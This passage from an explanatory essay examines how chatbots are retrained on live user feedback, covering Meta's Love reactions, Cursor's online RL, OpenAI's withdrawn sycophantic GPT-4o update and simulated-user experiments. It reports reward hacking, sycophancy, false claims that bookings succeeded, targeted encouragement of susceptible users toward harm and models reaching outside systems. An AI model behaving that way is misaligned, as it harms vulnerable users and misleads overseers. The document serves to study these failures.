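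Sampling continues after release, however. If a chatbot has 500 million users who each receive ten replies a week, and one reply in a million is dangerous, it sends 5,000 dangerous replies a week. These count as exploratory only if the developer uses logged user reactions to help train the next version. In that case, every sampled reply is an experiment, even though nobody chose it for that purpose.

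Starting with a competent model can also make a bad reply more harmful, because the error is harder to notice. The Cambridge caller who was offered a French restaurant after saying goodbye knew at once that something was wrong, but a patient may not notice a wrong dose in fluent, confident advice.

The reward can still be wrong, because a reward model scores only the text of a reply, not what happens to the user afterwards. Training builds errors in the reward model into the policy, so the same fault can appear in millions of conversations on the day of release. Several developers also disclosed in 2026 that tool-using models had reached outside systems during training or tests, so training before release protects outsiders only if the developer keeps the model contained.

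### How released chatbots learn from their users

Developers' accounts from 2025 and 2026 mostly describe periodic retraining. In the year after GPT-4o's launch in May 2024, OpenAI released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness. Users influenced these updates through their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which could become part of the reward, and through A/B tests, which randomly assign people to the old or the new model. A small number of users tried each candidate version, and OpenAI compared ratings, usage patterns and users' choices between two replies shown side by side.

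#### Love reactions at Meta

Han and colleagues describe in more detail how a rating becomes a reward. Users of Meta AI can attach a heart emoji, called a Love reaction, to any reply, and do so for about one reply in a thousand. The researchers chose this signal partly because it correlated with continued use. When the share of hearts in a new user's first-day feedback was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher.

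They trained a reward model on a million examples, a tenth of which had received a heart, to predict the chance of a Love reaction. They then combined it with separate reward models for helpfulness and safety, whose weights stayed at 0.7 and 0.3. Three versions, which differed only in the weight on Love, went to randomly assigned users, with at least a million prompts each:

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
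|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on Love | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Love reactions per million replies | about 1,000 | about 1,097 | about 1,280 |
| Change in helpfulness score | None | −4% | −16% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The aggressive version gained about 280 Love reactions per million replies, but it also sent about 20,800 more replies per million that contained "bye". People tend to give a Love reaction as they leave, so replies with "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as average to have received one, and the policy learned to end conversations. It answered one user's greeting by saying how nice it had been to chat. Both versions trained on Love reactions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

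The reward model also gave valid refusals lower scores, since few people give a heart to a chatbot that refuses a request. Filtering the training data barely helped, so Han and colleagues relied on the safety reward to offset this bias. The safety score still fell somewhat in both versions.

The trial shows that ratings from live users can change a large chatbot in the intended direction, but that giving those ratings more weight soon damages other qualities. Love reactions rose by 28%, but 99.87% of the aggressive version's replies received none, so the reward provides very little information about most conversations.

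#### Fifteen generations of chatbot characters

Nie and colleagues also began with users' reactions but decided against using them directly as the reward. Users often gave a thumbs-up to the final answer but not to a useful clarifying question, which taught the reward model to favor long answers over questions. They also gave it at the end of a chat, where flattery is common. The team therefore based its main reward on comparisons of replies by trained annotators. It used predictions of whether a user would continue the chat or give a thumbs-up only to help select examples for supervised training.

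The project produced 15 versions, eight of them after the public launch in July 2024. The researchers ran a seven-day A/B test on each of those eight, typically with 10% of traffic in each group. They measured breadth, roughly how regularly people used the characters, and depth, which is how much people used them if they used them at all. Seven of the eight improved on their predecessors, with gains of up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth.

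The exception, version 12, changed breadth by only 0.05% and reduced depth by 2.9%. The reward model had scored its replies higher than the previous version's on 70.7% of prompts from public users, an unusually high figure, but on only 43.7% of prompts from internal testers. The policy had learned to raise its reward model scores in ways that didn't make its replies more appealing to people. From then on, the team aimed for a win rate of about 60% and treated anything above 65% as a warning.

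This safeguard limits how far a policy can exploit the reward model between releases, much as Amazon's replication caps limited each routing update. But the live test measured only how much people used the characters, so a character that kept a lonely user talking all night would have raised both measures. The product had to rely on its other checks to prevent that sort of harm. These included safety classifiers, manual reviews and red teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful replies.

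The team was under pressure to retrain often because fresh conversations were valuable for training. In one comparison, a model trained on prompts from the latest version's users achieved 10.6% more depth than one trained on prompts collected with earlier versions.

#### Learning from old conversations

A company can also learn from what users write without trying anything new on them. In WildChat, a public collection of over a million conversations with ChatGPT, Jin and colleagues found that 26.5% of users' messages were second attempts that included some feedback, such as a request for more detail, while only 1.25% expressed satisfaction. Corrections therefore give a company much more to learn from than signs of approval such as heart emojis.

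In one of their methods, a model reads the correction and rewrites the reply that prompted it. Training then makes the rewrite more likely and the original less likely, unless a reward model rates the rewrite lower. In a version for mathematics, simulated users pointed out which step was wrong without giving the answer, and average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks rose from 26.5% to 31.8%.

No user received an exploratory reply in either case, though nobody knows how the original user would have reacted to the rewrite.

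### Updates every few hours

Cursor, which makes a programming tool rather than a general chatbot, updates its models much more often, and its example shows what frequent live updates require. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain (2025) describe a model that suggests a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. They call their approach unusual because most other providers train on fixed datasets or paid labels and release a new model every few months.

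In a simplified version of their reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one loses 0.25 and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, a suggestion has an expected reward of

$$0.75p-0.25(1-p)=p-0.25$$

The model therefore gains from making a suggestion only when *p* is above 25%. When it is unsure, it can suggest nothing, which is harmless. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate, which implies that users accepted about the same number of suggestions with fewer interruptions.

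Learning this way requires recent data. The method estimates how the average reward *J* changes with the model's parameters θ from the actions *a* that the model took in states *s*:

$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,R(s,a)\big]$$

The equation holds only if the current policy chose the actions, so after every update the company has to deploy the new version to users to collect more data, which takes 1.5 to 2 hours. If one version served all users for two hours, it would handle about 33 million requests before the next one replaced it.

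In March 2026, the company extended the approach to Composer, a model that edits code and runs commands. A full cycle takes about five hours, according to Jackson, Trapani and colleagues in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. The software collects billions of tokens from users' sessions, converts users' reactions into rewards, updates the model and runs automatic tests. If the tests show no significant decline, the new version goes into service. In A/B tests, edits by the improved model stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages.

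Live training also exposed two faults in the reward. The training software originally discarded any example in which the model issued an invalid command, so the model learned to issue one when it was likely to fail. The developers fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures. The model also learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits, because it was not penalized for code it hadn't written. The developers noticed this when the rate of edits fell.

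Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in live use than in simulation, because people who are trying to get work done will object. The argument is plausible for a programming tool, where the user can see whether the code works and usually reacts within an hour. It is much less convincing for advice about health or relationships, where a bad reply can please the user at first and cause harm weeks later.

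The five-hour cycle also leaves little time to check each update. A seven-day comparison like Meta's would span about 33 updates. A chatbot that learned this quickly would have to rely mainly on automatic tests, which detect only the faults that someone has thought to test for.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Both kinds of check can miss a fault, as happened with a ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025. The company began releasing a new version of GPT-4o on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The model was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It also validated people's doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that the behaviour was unacceptable. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation, and on Monday it began restoring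 the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI published two explanations. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the fault to too much focus on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. In the second, on 2 May, OpenAI said the update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, made changes to memory and used more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

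Giving user approval more weight can make a flattering reply outscore an honest one. Suppose the honest reply scores 0.8 on the main reward and 0.4 on user approval, while the flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.7. If approval has 10% of the weight, the honest reply wins by 0.76 to 0.61. At 50%, the flattering reply wins by 0.65 to 0.60. The flattering reply wins whenever approval has above 40% of the weight, although the replies and what the two signals measure stay the same. These numbers are invented, since OpenAI's accounts give no weights.

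The tests before release gave mixed results:

- Automatic tests, including those of behaviour, generally looked good.
- The small group of users in the A/B test seemed to like the new model.
- Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, though they didn't specifically report sycophancy.
- No test that could affect the release measured sycophancy, although the company had researchers working on related problems.

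OpenAI released the model because users had responded well to it, and later called this the wrong decision. It said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat faults such as deception, unreliability and poor personality as reasons to block a release, even when the A/B results are good. It also planned an optional early test phase for some updates, and promised to give expert testers' impressions more weight and to announce even small changes.

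#### Exploration risk or a badly chosen reward

The model produced the flattering replies mostly because training had made them likely, not because it was exploring. It would have kept flattering people even if OpenAI had removed all randomness from its sampling. A more cautious exploration rule wouldn't have helped either, because flattery scored well on OpenAI's measures. The main causes were a badly balanced reward and tests that, like the reward, failed to register flattery as a problem. Callers in the 2011 trial had made a similar error possible by rating unfinished calls as successes.

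The release did involve exploration, since the A/B test, like Google's comparison of conversation planners, tried a whole new version on a small group. But the test measured roughly what the reward had already measured, whether users liked the replies, so the result was predictably favourable. The full release then exposed the fault, on a product with 500 million weekly users. A staged release can limit harm only if at least one of its measures can detect that harm.

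The old version was back within about five days of the first release, though some users may have acted on the model's encouragement by then.

### Models that single out susceptible users

A sycophantic model that flatters everyone is fairly easy to notice. Experiments with simulated users suggest that training on ratings can also produce a model that behaves well with most people and badly with a few. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained for safety. In each round, simulated users talked to the latest version and gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and the researchers updated the model on those ratings. They used four settings in which a harmful reply could earn a good rating:

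- **Therapy.** Users wanted support for things like drug use or violence, and the model learned to encourage them.
- **Bookings.** The booking software failed without the user seeing it, and the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded.
- **Advice.** Users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and the model learned to leave out the drawbacks.
- **Politics.** The model learned to agree strongly with a user's opinions, however extreme.

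The original model behaved well almost everywhere and explored only through ordinary sampling, but the harmful behaviour still appeared within a few rounds. A slightly more indulgent reply than usual could earn a better rating, and each round then began from a more indulgent model, so the model didn't need to produce an extreme reply at the start.

In the therapy setting, the researchers then assumed that only 2% of users would reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from their descriptions and encourage them, while giving everyone else suitable advice.

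Averaging the reward across users explains why. Suppose 2% of users are susceptible to encouragement to hurt themselves or others. Honest advice gets a thumbs-up from 80% of ordinary users and 30% of susceptible ones, while encouragement gets one from 10% and 90%. Giving everyone honest advice gets approval in 79% of conversations, and giving everyone encouragement gets it in under 12%. A model that gives honest advice to ordinary users and encouragement to susceptible ones gets approval in 80.2%. An A/B test would show a 1.2 percentage point improvement over honest advice for everyone, even though 20,000 of every million users would be encouraged to hurt themselves or others.

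If a company ran these rounds with real customers, the susceptible ones would receive each round's replies, and their ratings would make the next round worse. Sampling would then be an exploration risk that falls almost entirely on the people least able to recognise it.

#### Safeguards that partly failed

Williams and colleagues mixed safety examples into the training data, up to 75% of the total, but this had little effect on the harmful behaviour. They also had a second language model remove harmful conversations before each update. This often helped, but in the booking setting it replaced one deception with another. The model stopped falsely claiming success and instead tried to talk users out of the trip, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather.

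Standard tests missed most of the problem. When 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model scored the same as the original on tests for sycophancy and toxic language. OpenAI's new sycophancy tests might therefore catch another model that flatters everyone but miss one that flatters only users who seem dependent. A better test would include conversations with the kinds of people who appear in the training data, even the rare ones.

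Reading the model's reasoning was also an unreliable check. When the researchers asked it to reason before replying, it almost always justified harmful encouragement as being for the user's own good.

The experiment's greatest weakness is that all the users were simulated. The researchers described the advice setting as unrealistic, and in the main 2% experiment the user descriptions hinted that the susceptible users were gullible. The effect persisted without that hint, and harmful behaviour also increased in Google's Gemma-2 models, the largest of which had 27 billion parameters. Nobody could ethically repeat the therapy experiment on real people, so it is unclear how many real users would give such ratings and how clearly their messages would identify them.

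#### Later experiments

*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) returns to the therapy, advice and political settings, again with simulated users who reward harmful replies. Safety training reduced harm in some cases and increased it in others, depending on how the researchers had designed the setting. This fits the mixed results of the earlier safeguards, and it means that a developer can't assume a safety-trained model will stay safe when it is trained further on a new reward.

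*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) used a different reward, the amount by which a reply changed the other party's beliefs. Training on this reward alone substantially increased misaligned behaviour, including fabrication, because the reward didn't depend on whether the persuasion was honest. The researchers then gave the model explicit guidance on strategy, started from a stronger model and added alignment to the reward. Together, these changes could improve both conduct and persuasiveness, even in smaller models.
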